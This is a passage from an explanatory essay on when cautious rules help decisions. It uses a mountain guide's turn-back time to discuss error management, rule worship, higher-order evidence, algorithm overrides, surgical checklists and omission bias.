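Inherited fears might be better evidence, since nobody's analysis produced them. What they are evidence of depends on how natural selection made people cautious. To explain biases in thinking, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argued in *The Paranoid Optimist* that selection should have favoured error management, the strategy of leaning toward the less harmful error.

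McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, objected that the theory could equally describe a bias in behaviour rather than belief. If a mistake could do serious harm, an animal has a reason to act cautiously, but it can do so while judging the danger correctly. In their example, George Clooney is at a bar, and a missed opportunity matters so much more to him than a slap in the face that he should approach any woman with more than a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that exactly 2% are interested, he will approach every woman and get slapped 98% of the time. He looks deluded, but his beliefs are accurate. The guide's beliefs are also accurate when she turns back from a slope she knows will probably hold.

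Cautious behaviour is therefore poor evidence of exaggerated beliefs. McKay and Efferson say the same about coughing. People cough when there is no real threat because coughing does little harm and disease can do a lot, and this can happen without any misjudgment. In their model, someone may become more careful because they think danger is more likely, think one error is much worse than the other, or are surer that this difference applies in their situation. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell which of these has happened.

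In their view, exaggerated beliefs would be an advantage only if something prevented accurate ones. When an object is approaching, for example, it is best to estimate its arrival time correctly and get ready early. But if the estimate is going to be wrong, it is usually better to expect the object too soon than too late.

In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) suggest why people might have evolved biased beliefs instead of relying on cautious actions alone. People who could estimate probabilities and harms accurately might manage without such beliefs, but brains can't keep track of all that information. A biased belief might also take less effort or time to use, or be easier to evolve from what was already there. And because selection works by small improvements, it might have settled on a biased belief when every route to something better passed through something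 worse. These explanations are plausible, but they are mostly possibilities, not measurements of what brains can do.

Evidence for biased beliefs is hard to get. In one experiment, people who had to predict a random sequence of hits and misses guessed as though hits came in streaks. McKay and Efferson point out that no way of guessing would have earned more than any other, so someone who knew the sequence was random could have guessed the same way. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) combined a model with an experiment and found support for the simpler explanation, that people make minor errors more often to avoid serious ones. In their model, a biased mind could distort beliefs, but beliefs often still moved in the right direction unless the bias was strong.

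If fear works like a sensitive smoke alarm, the guide would be wrong to take it as a sign that an accident is likely. The alarm is so sensitive because the possible loss is large, so raising her estimate of the risk because she feels afraid would count the size of the loss twice.

Evolution may have had to rely on exaggerated beliefs to make people careful. The guide can instead train herself to start down at 14:00 while still believing that the risk of continuing is 3%.

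## Should the rule be followed when the case looks like an exception?

On some afternoons the guide will think the risk is much lower than 3%. Suppose the snow is firm, the sky is clear, and at 14:00 she puts the added risk at 0.2%. She made her rule for more dangerous days. An override means setting a rule aside because the present case looks like an exception. If she overrides whenever she feels like it, she might as well not have a rule, but if she never does, she will sometimes turn back for no good reason.

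### Rule worship

Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) gives the best-known argument against following a rule without exception. It defends act-utilitarianism, which Smart called "extreme", against the "restricted" view that people should judge acts by rules and judge only the rules by their consequences. Smart imagined a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases, and he agreed that following it is an excellent bet for anyone who lacks the time or impartiality to calculate. But he wrote that it would be "superstitious rule-worship" to keep the rule after doing the calculation, having complete faith in its impartiality, and knowing that breaking the rule this time will prevent some misery.

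The charge is especially awkward for the guide because she adopted her rule only for its results. Someone who thinks promises matter in themselves can give a reason for keeping a promise even when keeping it does no good. But if the guide knows that turning back will have a worse result today, her original reason for the rule doesn't support following it.

Smart also thought Mill's comparison with the nautical almanac was misleading, because the almanac has no exceptions. He imagined a different astronomy, in which the tables give a ship's position correctly in 99% of cases and a long direct calculation is always correct. Sailors in a hurry would be sensible to use the tables. But it would be absurd for them to do the calculation, find that it disagreed with the tables, and steer by the tables anyway.

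He conceded that sailors might do better to stick to the almanac if they were likely enough to make mistakes in the direct calculation. If the almanac is wrong 1% of the time, a sailor's own calculation is wrong 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, then the almanac is right in about 84% of the cases where the two disagree. A sailor who makes a mistake in only one calculation in a thousand should trust the calculation, which will be right in about 91% of disagreements.

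Smart made the same allowance for bias. An unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. Smart thought such a man would be more likely to reach the correct utilitarian answer by trusting ordinary morality.

So the charge of rule worship applies to someone who follows the rule despite *knowing* that the case is an exception, but not to someone who follows it when the case merely seems like one. But advice to override the rule when you know the case is an exception is not very useful, because people who wrongly think they know will follow it too.

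### A pilot short of oxygen

Philosophers have studied a similar problem about belief. A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) is a pilot called Aisha, who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) discusses a version in which Aisha's dials and maps support one answer to a degree of 0.99. She correctly works out that she has enough. Then she realizes that at her altitude she is at great risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do this kind of reasoning at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

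One view, steadfastness, is that Aisha should stay 99% confident, because the state of her brain doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. The other, calibrationism, is that her confidence should drop to 50%, because she has no good reason to think she is one of the pilots who got it right. Calibrationists say this even if, unknown to her, she isn't impaired at all.

If Aisha could be sure of believing whatever her instruments supported, she would expect this steadfastness to give her more accurate beliefs than dropping to 50% would. Schoenfield replies that this makes steadfastness the better plan to carry out, but it may still be the worse plan to make, because someone who makes a plan can fail to carry it out. She compares it to planning a holiday on the moon, which would be more exciting than camping, but a person who plans to go there will probably spend the holiday unhappily at home.

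Suppose a belief scores 1 minus the square of its distance from the truth, so that certainty in a truth scores 1 and certainty in a falsehood scores 0. This is one of the standard scoring rules to which Schoenfield's argument applies.

| Confidence Aisha plans to have in the answer her instruments support | Average score if she identifies that answer correctly | Average score if she identifies it half the time |
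|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A pilot who may be impaired does best by planning to be 50% confident, although one who always identifies the right answer does best by being 99% confident. If pilots at that altitude were right 80% of the time, the best plan would be to be 80% confident.

For the guide, "go on when the day is an exception" is like steadfastness in being the best plan to carry out but not the best plan to make. Carrying it out over her 1,000 late days would gain her 20 units, but making it would lose her 178, given her actual accuracy. "Turn back at 14:00" scores 0 whether she makes the plan or carries it out, provided she can still read her watch. Schoenfield similarly assumes that Aisha's impairment won't stop her from lowering her confidence to 50%.

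Schoenfield doesn't think the difficulty of meeting a standard of rationality excuses anyone from it. For example, sports fans who can't help being too hopeful about their own team still have irrational beliefs. She objects to steadfastness because a different plan predictably gives better results.

A person who made a plan in advance still needs a reason to care about it when the time comes to act. Plans are usually judged by how accurate a person would be if they carried them out. In discussing this approach, Schoenfield acknowledges that someone who has since changed their mind can ask why their earlier view should count, and she does not try to answer them. The guide on the ridge could ask the same question about the plan she made at home.

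### Does a good disposition make its acts rational?

One possible answer is that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. Parfit disagreed, and described the man who makes himself mad to foil a robber as a case of rational irrationality. Someone might also train himself to ignore all threats so that nobody will bother to make them. If someone threatens him anyway and ignoring the threat will get him killed, ignoring it is irrational, even if the training was sensible.

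Smart had taken a similar view of a case in which someone saves a drowning man near Berchtesgaden in 1938, then learns that the man is Hitler. By Smart's standard, the rescue was wrong, but he would still praise the rescuer, because a readiness to save drowning people usually does good.

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a puzzle that makes the separation harder to maintain. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would arrive by morning, and you wouldn't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

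You know that by tomorrow afternoon you will already have been paid or missed your chance, so drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Kavka concluded that you would find it hard, if not impossible, to intend to drink it, because you can't intend to do something you know you'll have no reason to do.

David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to base morality on rational self-interest, argued that you do have a reason to drink the toxin. On his view, it can be rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made the plan. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so you can rationally drink the toxin, and therefore you can rationally intend to. Gauthier had once defended carrying out a threat even after it had failed to deter anyone. His later test rules that out, because people who carry out a failed threat end up worse off than if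 they had never made it.

Many people find it hard to accept that anyone should drink the toxin once the money is in the bank. But the guide needs Gauthier's argument less than someone facing Kavka's billionaire does. In the puzzle, the whole reward comes from having the intention, while most of the benefit of the guide's rule comes from actually turning back on dangerous days. Turning back on a day she knows is an exception adds nothing to that benefit. The rule also helps because clients know she never reopens the question. If they would start arguing again after a single override, she can count that as a reason against going on today, and even Parfit and Smart could agree that she should turn back.

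It is also unclear what Gauthier's test would imply for her. If the plan is her policy for the whole season, following it leaves her better off than having no policy, but if it is only her plan for today, and today really is safe, she would have done better without it.

### When not to reconsider

Parfit, Kavka and Gauthier mainly considered people who know what their options are worth. The philosophers Michael Bratman and Richard Holton also asked whether a person should reopen the question at all.

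Bratman pointed out that plans would be of little use to people with limited time if they constantly reconsidered them. He thought a person can be rational in not reconsidering a plan if they are following habits about when to reconsider that serve them well overall. Such a person might keep a plan they would have changed if they had reconsidered it.

Bratman later added a test based on regret. A pianist who performs every evening is having dinner with a friend before a performance, and the friend offers her a second glass of wine. She has already decided to refuse it, but once the wine is in front of her, she would rather drink it. If she refuses, she will be glad later, and if she drinks it and plays badly, she will wish she hadn't. Bratman thought this gives her a reason to stick to her plan. In the toxin puzzle, the plan to drink the toxin fails the test, because anyone who follows it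 will regret it the next day.

The test works less well for rare accidents. Suppose the guide keeps climbing on 98 ordinary late days that she has mistaken for exceptions. If the risk of an accident is 3% each day, she will reach the summit and return safely on about 95 of them, with nothing to regret. The test can help her only if she asks what she would think if she had accurate figures, rather than how she would feel after a safe descent.

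Holton studied resolutions, which are intentions people form to resist desires they expect to have later. In his view, temptation often changes what people judge to be best, as well as what they want. A smoker who has resolved to quit may sincerely conclude, with a cigarette in hand, that one more would be worth it. If she reconsiders her resolution then, changing her mind may even be reasonable, given how things look to her. But she can still be rational in refusing to reconsider.

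She can refuse and still remember why she decided to quit. Holton distinguished rehearsing the reasons for a resolution from reconsidering it. The guide can remind herself at 14:00 that late parties run a 3% risk without asking whether that figure applies today. She should reconsider if she learns something she couldn't have taken into account at home, such as the news that a client has been hurt, but not because a client pleads with her, since she expected that.

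Bratman and Holton do not fully answer Smart, because he imagined someone who has already finished the calculation and so can no longer avoid thinking about it. Like Aisha, the guide then has to decide how much to trust her result.

### When one act stands for many

Even a correct override might do harm later. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, described in detail what people gain from having principles. Principles help them test their judgment, because a judge who can't find an acceptable rule that fits both her verdict and other clear cases should reconsider the verdict. They reassure others, who can plan around a principled person's behaviour. They save effort by ruling out some options, and they can make a person's life more coherent. Nozick was most interested in how they help people resist temptation.

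He drew on the work of the psychologist George Ainslie, who studied why people give in to temptations they had planned to resist. Suppose a reward of value A feels worth A/(1 + d) when it is d days away. A dessert is worth 4 when eaten, and skipping it brings a benefit worth 10 three days later. A week before the meal, the dessert feels worth 0.5 and the later benefit about 0.9. At the table, the dessert feels worth 4 and the later benefit only 2.5. The preference reverses one day before the meal.

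Nozick asked why a person who wants dessert at the table shouldn't act on that preference. He suggested that the preference is unrepresentative, because for most of the time beforehand she prefers to skip dessert, and she will be glad afterward if she did. He did not regard this test as conclusive, and it has the same weakness as Bratman's test when most people who give in come to no harm.

According to Nozick, a principle such as "never eat snacks between meals" helps by making one act stand for all acts of its kind. The snacker then compares the pleasure of one snack with the harm of snacking for years, rather than with the small harm of that one snack. Breaking the principle once does not force her to break it again, but she has no reason to expect she will behave differently next time. The failure may also discourage her, which makes another one more likely.

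The effect of going on today on the guide's later choices could be a reason to turn back even on a true exception. Suppose going on today would gain 1 unit but make her one percentage point more likely to go on during each of her next 100 ordinary late days, at a loss of 2 units each time. She would then lose a total of 2 units on average over those days. Going on today would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance by less than half a percentage point.

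Smart could accept this reasoning, because it counts the later harm among the consequences of today's act. In his example, a man on a desert island secretly promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, but later decides that a hospital could do more good with it. Smart counted the slight weakening of the man's habit of keeping promises as a harm, but still thought the money should go to the hospital. He admitted that in practice he would probably keep the promise himself.

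How much overriding a habit weakens it depends on whether the person can distinguish that occasion from the next temptation. Nozick thought the distinction must be one that will still matter to her later. The fact that there was a fixed rope probably will, because on most days there isn't one, but the fact that the afternoon looked unusually good won't, because many afternoons look that way.

Nozick therefore recommended principles that make violations obvious, so that people can't pretend they have kept them. A guide knows whether she turned back at 14:00, but she could argue with herself about whether she turned back "reasonably early". He also thought a less ideal principle might be better if it were easier to keep. But he warned against adopting a principle of never breaking any principle, because that makes each small lapse much more damaging.

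Nozick gave an example of using one apparently irrational tendency to control another. Someone who knows she'll feel too lazy to go out on concert nights can buy tickets in advance, because she will hate to waste them. Economists advise people to ignore money they can't get back, but Nozick thought she might be unwise to take a pill that cured her of this feeling. The guide's dislike of breaking her rule on a safe day may be similar, since it also helps her keep the rule on other days.

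### How accurate does an override have to be?

Leave aside the effect on her habit. An override policy then pays if what the guide gains on the exceptions she recognizes is more than what she loses on the ordinary days she mistakes for exceptions. Suppose a share e of her late days are exceptions. She recognizes a share h of them and mistakes a share f of ordinary days for them. Going on gains G on an exception and loses C on an ordinary day. The condition is

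e × h × G > (1 − e) × f × C.

With the figures from the 1,000-day example, this becomes 0.018 > 1.96f, so overriding the rule helps only if f is below about 0.9%. Her actual rate is about eleven times that. For overriding to help, any sign she relies on must be more than 98 times as common on exceptions as on ordinary days.

The limit changes a lot with the circumstances. These figures assume that she still recognizes 90% of exceptions.

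| Share of days that are exceptions | Gain on an exception | Loss on an ordinary day | Highest share of ordinary days she can mistake for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 5% |
| 2% | 10 | 2 | 9.2% |
| 2% | 1 | 20 | 0.09% |

The third row could describe days when someone needs rescuing. It shows why a person who would keep a rule when breaking it brings a small benefit can reasonably break it for a large one, even when she is no surer of her judgment.

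It would take the guide a long time to show that she meets the 0.9% limit. She could keep following the rule, note each late day whether she would have overridden it, and later compare her notes with a reliable report on the slope. But a guide whose real rate was right at the limit would have a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 325 ordinary late days. At 20 late days a season, it would take more than 16 seasons to collect that many notes.

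She doesn't lose much in the meantime. Overriding the rule perfectly would gain her only 0.4 units a season, while overriding it at her actual accuracy would lose her about 3.6. Smart is right that she sometimes does worse than she could if she turns back in every exceptional case, but trying to avoid those losses could easily do more harm.

An override in favour of caution needs less evidence. Suppose that at 13:00 going on is normally worth +0.7, but the guide sees something that might make the slope as dangerous as it is on an ordinary late day, when going on is worth −2. Turning back is the better choice if she thinks the chance of that much danger is above about 26%. To go on after 14:00, she needs to be more than 67% sure that the day is an exception. So her rule can reasonably be strict about going on late while leaving her free to turn back early.

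### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. Suppose a sociologist has a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, it would not be sensible to stick to the formula.

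A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because a doctor can confirm it, it obviously affects whether someone goes out, and it is too rare for the formula to have included it. A sociologist's comment that the professor "didn't seem in the mood" might be some evidence, but someone could say something similar about almost anyone. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula identify too many exceptions.

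For the guide, a newly fixed rope is like the broken leg, a good reason to make an exception. She can see it and test it, she knows roughly how much it reduces the risk, and she didn't know about it when she made the rule. A feeling that the snow is unusually good is a weaker reason, more like an impression of the professor's mood.

The rope is therefore a good trigger for reconsidering, although someone must still judge whether it is secure. If a fact like this comes up often enough, she can add it to the rule so that it no longer requires an override.

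### Formulas and the people who override them

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe what they believe was the first comparison of a formula with expert judgment, a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than his count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every one.

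In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale predicted how well patients would do. Across the 343 patients in Grove and Meehl's figures, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. Many of the items were clinicians' own impressions, so human judgment was useful for supplying the information even though the scale was better at combining it.

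Grove and Meehl also summarize a review of 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. They counted a difference in accuracy as meaningful if it was at least as large as the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Mechanical methods, such as formulas, were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. Clinicians with more experience or training did little or no better against the mechanical methods. The full review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which combined 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

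In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more. The formula never had information that the clinicians lacked. The clinicians could therefore notice broken legs, and if these were common and easy to recognize, clinicians should have beaten the formula more often.

But these studies mostly compare using a formula for every case with using judgment for every case. Someone could be worse than a formula overall and still be right on the few occasions when they felt sure enough to overrule it. Grove and Meehl were impatient with clinicians who said they used both methods. A clinician predicting an outcome for a particular patient must still combine the facts somehow, and when the clinician's prediction differs from the formula's, only one of them can be used.

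Studies of actual overrides are more relevant to the guide. Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 companies that introduced a test for job applicants but let managers overrule it. The more often managers seemed to overrule the test, the worse their hires were on average. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had picked recommendations to overrule at random.

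The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. There was some evidence that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking recent events. So some people can override well, but it would be rash for anyone to assume they are one of them without a record of doing so.

These results support sticking to a tested rule, whether or not it is cautious. The algorithm recommends releasing many defendants, and a judge who overrules it by keeping one in jail may well consider this careful. The guide's rule also has much less evidence behind it than a formula based on thousands of cases. If she chose 14:00 after an evening's thought, the poor record of people who overrule formulas is only weak evidence against overriding her rule.

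### Arguments that are too clever

A person can also encounter an argument that a whole principle is mistaken, or that it doesn't apply to people in their unusual position. In November 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that some styles of reasoning are too easy to abuse. He called a style "galaxy brain resistant" if people can't easily use it to justify what they had already decided to do for other reasons. He compared this to falsifiability in science, since a style that can support any conclusion gives no support to the one a person prefers.

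Buterin took his examples from the cryptocurrency, artificial intelligence and effective altruism communities. He recommended holding principles about what one will and won't do that are firm enough to override a persuasive argument, and avoiding incentives that distort one's thinking. For example, he advised people who want to make AI safer not to work for a company that speeds up progress toward the most capable fully autonomous systems. A person who takes such a job can easily find reasons why their presence does more good than harm.

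If sound arguments for breaking a principle are as rare as the guide's exceptions, and people judge arguments no better than she judges days, most of the arguments that convince them will be unsound. The problem is worse if they mostly hear arguments from people who stand to gain from the principle being broken.

The obvious objection is that a principle strong enough to block bad arguments will also block good ones. *Future-proof ethics* notes that the United States and other nations in the Americas condoned plantation slavery until the mid-nineteenth century, and that many people alive today have grandparents who were born in states where women couldn't vote. Someone who trusted only the accepted principles of the time would have resisted the arguments for abolishing slavery and for letting women vote. People who refuse to act on any unfamiliar argument may avoid being fooled, but they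 may also miss whole categories of worthwhile action.

Buterin's advice does not require anyone to accept the principles of their own society, and "never own another person" is as firm a principle as any. But people have to get their principles from somewhere, and slaveholders had firm ones too. It may help to ask whether an argument would allow the person who accepts it to benefit himself. A slaveholder persuaded to free his slaves gave up wealth, while an official persuaded to take a bribe for the greater good gains money. Arguments like the official's deserve more suspicion, although unselfish people can also talk themselves into doing harm.

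A person can also keep a principle for now while examining the argument against it. This is reasonable when waiting does little harm, as is usually the case when a guide waits until winter to change her turn-back time. It was much less reasonable to ask enslaved people to wait while their owners thought the matter over.

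## Do cautious rules improve decisions in practice?

A guide who waits until winter to reconsider her turn-back time is relying on herself to follow it until then. People often make sensible rules and then ignore them, so a cautious rule does little good unless they can train themselves to follow it.

### If it is 14:00

In *Implementation Intentions*, the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran cite a review of health behaviours, such as exercise and cancer screening, in which people acted on their good intentions only 53% of the time. Some forget or miss the opportunity. Others have second thoughts at the critical moment, which is the guide's main problem.

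Gollwitzer and Sheeran recommend an if-then plan. The guide tells herself, "If it is 14:00, then I will turn the party round," instead of merely resolving to climb safely. Choosing the cue in advance makes her more likely to notice it, and linking it to a response makes the response more automatic. In one experiment, people who had made such a plan for collecting a coupon were quicker to recognize words connected with its location, such as "corridor", and more likely to collect the coupon. The plan works somewhat like a habit, but she can make it in an evening rather than over a season.

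Gollwitzer and Sheeran's meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), combined 94 tests and found that people with a plan did better by an average of 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people who have only the goal. The effect was 0.61 for getting started and 0.77 for not getting sidetracked. Gollwitzer and Sheeran also describe a study in which 55% of patients without a plan took their medication on schedule over a month, compared with 79% of those with one. Across a larger set of 642 tests, effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of outcome. Plans helped more when people were highly motivated and rehearsed them.

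Disappointing a client who has saved for years is harder than taking a pill, so the guide shouldn't expect exactly these results. The tests also measure whether people reach their goals, not whether the goals are good. The guide could use the same kind of plan to pursue a bad goal, such as "If it is 14:00, then I will keep going."

### What people learn from outcomes

Experience can also change how much people rely on rules. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, report four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. A moral rule favoured one option, and a simple comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, participants read its outcome. In one randomly assigned group,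 following the rule always turned out well and breaking it always turned out badly; in the other group, the outcomes were reversed.

The first experiment gave these results.

| What turned out well | Chose the cost-benefit option in the first dilemma | Chose it in the last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit reasoning | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Following the rule | 55.7% | 44.3% |

Some participants seemed to learn about the two methods in general, not just about whether to act or hold back. In the fourth experiment, these participants later took what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers, after an average of about two hours. What they had learned still affected their moral convictions and how they divided money between charities.

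So people can learn to distrust rules as quickly as they learn to trust them. General learning was also less common when rules worked. In the second experiment, it best explained the choices of 28% of participants for whom rules worked, compared with 89% of those for whom cost-benefit reasoning worked. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because cost-benefit reasoning is a single method, while each dilemma involved a different rule. The guide's task is easier in this respect because she has one rule to learn and uses it in one kind of situation.

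The guide gets much worse feedback, however. In the experiments the better method succeeded every time, but a guide who breaks her rule usually gets down safely. If she learned from outcomes as the participants did, she would probably learn to break the rule.

The experiments also don't show that people can learn caution as such. Maier and colleagues tested whether a change in willingness to take risks could explain their results and found that it couldn't. They don't know how long the learning lasts, because the delay was only a few hours.

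### A checklist in the operating room

Surgical checklists are a better test of whether a cautious rule improves results, because hospitals record deaths and complications. At set points during an operation, the team stops and confirms aloud that it has taken basic precautions, such as marking the surgical site and giving antibiotics in time, without having to calculate how likely it is that someone forgot.

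Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients who had surgery before their hospital introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist with patients who had it afterward, at eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals after the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. They used the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced one.

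| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The falls in the pilot hospitals were statistically significant, and those in Ontario were not.

The pilot study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes during the same months could have contributed to the results. The checklist also came with considerable other help. Each hospital had a local leader and the support of its administration, and the researchers told the leader where existing practice was weak. Staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance. People may also behave more carefully when watched, but the results held after Haynes and colleagues adjusted for whether an observer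 was in the room.

They also recorded whether patients received all six of a set of basic safety measures. The share who did rose by 22.5 percentage points, from 34.2% to 56.7%. If those additional patients accounted for the whole fall in deaths, their risk of dying would have had to drop by about 3.1 percentage points, twice the average risk before the checklist. Unless those patients were at unusually high risk, something else must have helped. Perhaps other patients also received more of the six measures than before, though not all, or the teams communicated better.

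### Why Ontario was different

The checklists may have reduced deaths in Ontario even though the result wasn't statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the observed fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, a large benefit for so small a precaution. But the figures rule out an improvement as large as the one in the pilot hospitals, where the odds of death fell by about 47%.

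Part of the difference may be that Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with. About 61% of them went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the pilot study. The death rate in the pilot study also fell most in its poorer hospitals, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the richer ones it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

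Another possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the rule on paper without their staff acquiring the habit. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. In the pilot study, which recorded what staff did, more than 40% of patients still missed at least one of the six measures after the checklist was introduced. The Hospitalist published remarks from an editorial on the Ontario study by Dr. Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health under the heading *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

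Suppose faithful use of a checklist cuts deaths by a third, as in the richer pilot hospitals, but teams in Ontario used it faithfully in only one operation in four. Deaths would then fall by about 8%, which is close to what happened. But deaths would fall by the same amount if every team used the checklist faithfully and it prevented only 8% of deaths, so we can't tell from the death rates which explanation is right.

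It is also unclear whether training explains the different results. Urbach and colleagues note that the only studies to find effects like those in the pilot study included team training or a larger safety system with several checklists. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used some kind of special intervention or educational programme, though these may have varied greatly in quality. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late, which is some evidence against the idea that the late adopters were just unenthusiastic.

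A guiding company could easily repeat Ontario's possible mistake. If it requires guides to record when they turned back, some who turned back at 14:25 will write "14:00". The records will then show perfect compliance, and the owner won't be able to tell whether the rule works.

### Reluctance to vaccinate

Some cautious habits do harm even when people follow them faithfully. Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, describes an experiment that he and Ilana Ritov published in 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants then gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children that they would accept.

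If a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children and all that matters is whether the child survives, a parent should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9. These participants accepted about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, half the risk from the disease. The results were similar when participants imagined making policy for large numbers of children.

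Suppose a flu vaccine would kill 6 in 10,000 children, while the flu would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. If a policymaker who accepts at most 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 refuses the vaccine for a million children, 1,000 will die instead of 600. She may think of herself as cautious because she refused to do something that could kill a child, but her caution results in 400 more deaths.

Psychologists call this omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Some participants explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine, but less responsible, or not responsible at all, for deaths from the flu. Baron also reports that mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. That finding is a correlation, and the experiment asked about hypothetical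 choices.

Some people don't show the bias, and it can be reduced. In another experiment, 33 participants judged a tennis player who hoped his opponent would eat a salad dressing that would make the opponent ill. Ten thought it was worse for the player to recommend the dressing than to say nothing when the opponent chose it himself, and the other 23 saw no difference. In the vaccination case, the bias largely disappeared after participants considered an argument based on the Golden Rule, which asks people to choose as they would want others to choose for them. A child who wants to live has no reason to care whether a disease or a vaccine would cause the death.

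### Rules that people apply too widely

Baron thinks many such errors come from useful rules that people apply beyond the cases that support them. "Do no harm" is good advice for a child who has just hit his little brother. It usually remains good advice, partly because people who cause harm by acting are more likely to have meant it than people who cause harm by failing to act. But someone may still apply the rule to a vaccination programme, where neither choice is meant to hurt anyone.

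He compares this to students who learn to find the area of a parallelogram by multiplying its base by its height. Some use the formula on other shapes, where it gives the wrong answer, but fail to use it on a long parallelogram turned on its side. A student who remembers that the formula works because the parallelogram can be rearranged into a rectangle is less likely to make either mistake.

A trainee guide could misuse the 14:00 rule in both ways. Suppose the danger comes from afternoon sun softening the snow. If he knows only the time, he may turn back from a shaded route where the snow stays frozen all day. On an unusually hot day, he may keep going at 12:30 although the slope is already dangerous. He doesn't have to think about the reason each time he obeys the rule, but he needs to know it to tell when the rule applies.

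Baron's other examples show how firmly people hold such rules. In one study, participants set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth-control pills had injured someone without clear negligence. A higher penalty would lead the company to make a safer product in one case, but to stop making the product in the other, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most participants, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both cases. Baron suggests that a rule that usually deters harm had become a rule of retribution.

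People also apply "do no harm" to public policy. In a study of a proposed 100% tax on petrol, 48% of those who would vote against it thought it would do more good than harm overall. Of these, 85% said the tax was unfair and 75% objected that it would hurt some people.

Baron thinks overgeneralization is a plausible explanation but says that researchers still need direct evidence of how people acquire these rules. When he judges them to be mistakes, he also assumes that decisions should depend on their consequences. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will not accept that every reluctant parent made an error, and someone who thinks fairness matters in itself has a reason to vote against the tax. The guide can't defend her rule this way, because she adopted it only for its consequences.

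Crude rules may still be good enough. Baron grants that refining them takes effort, and that people who look for exceptions often find ones that suit themselves. But he points out that the difficulty of learning a better rule is no reason to be confident in a bad one. Sometimes the best remedy is to keep the simple rule but be more willing to reconsider individual cases. That advice suits a government with months to decide on a vaccine, but it would be dangerous for a guide on a ridge at 14:00.

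### A principle that forbids everything

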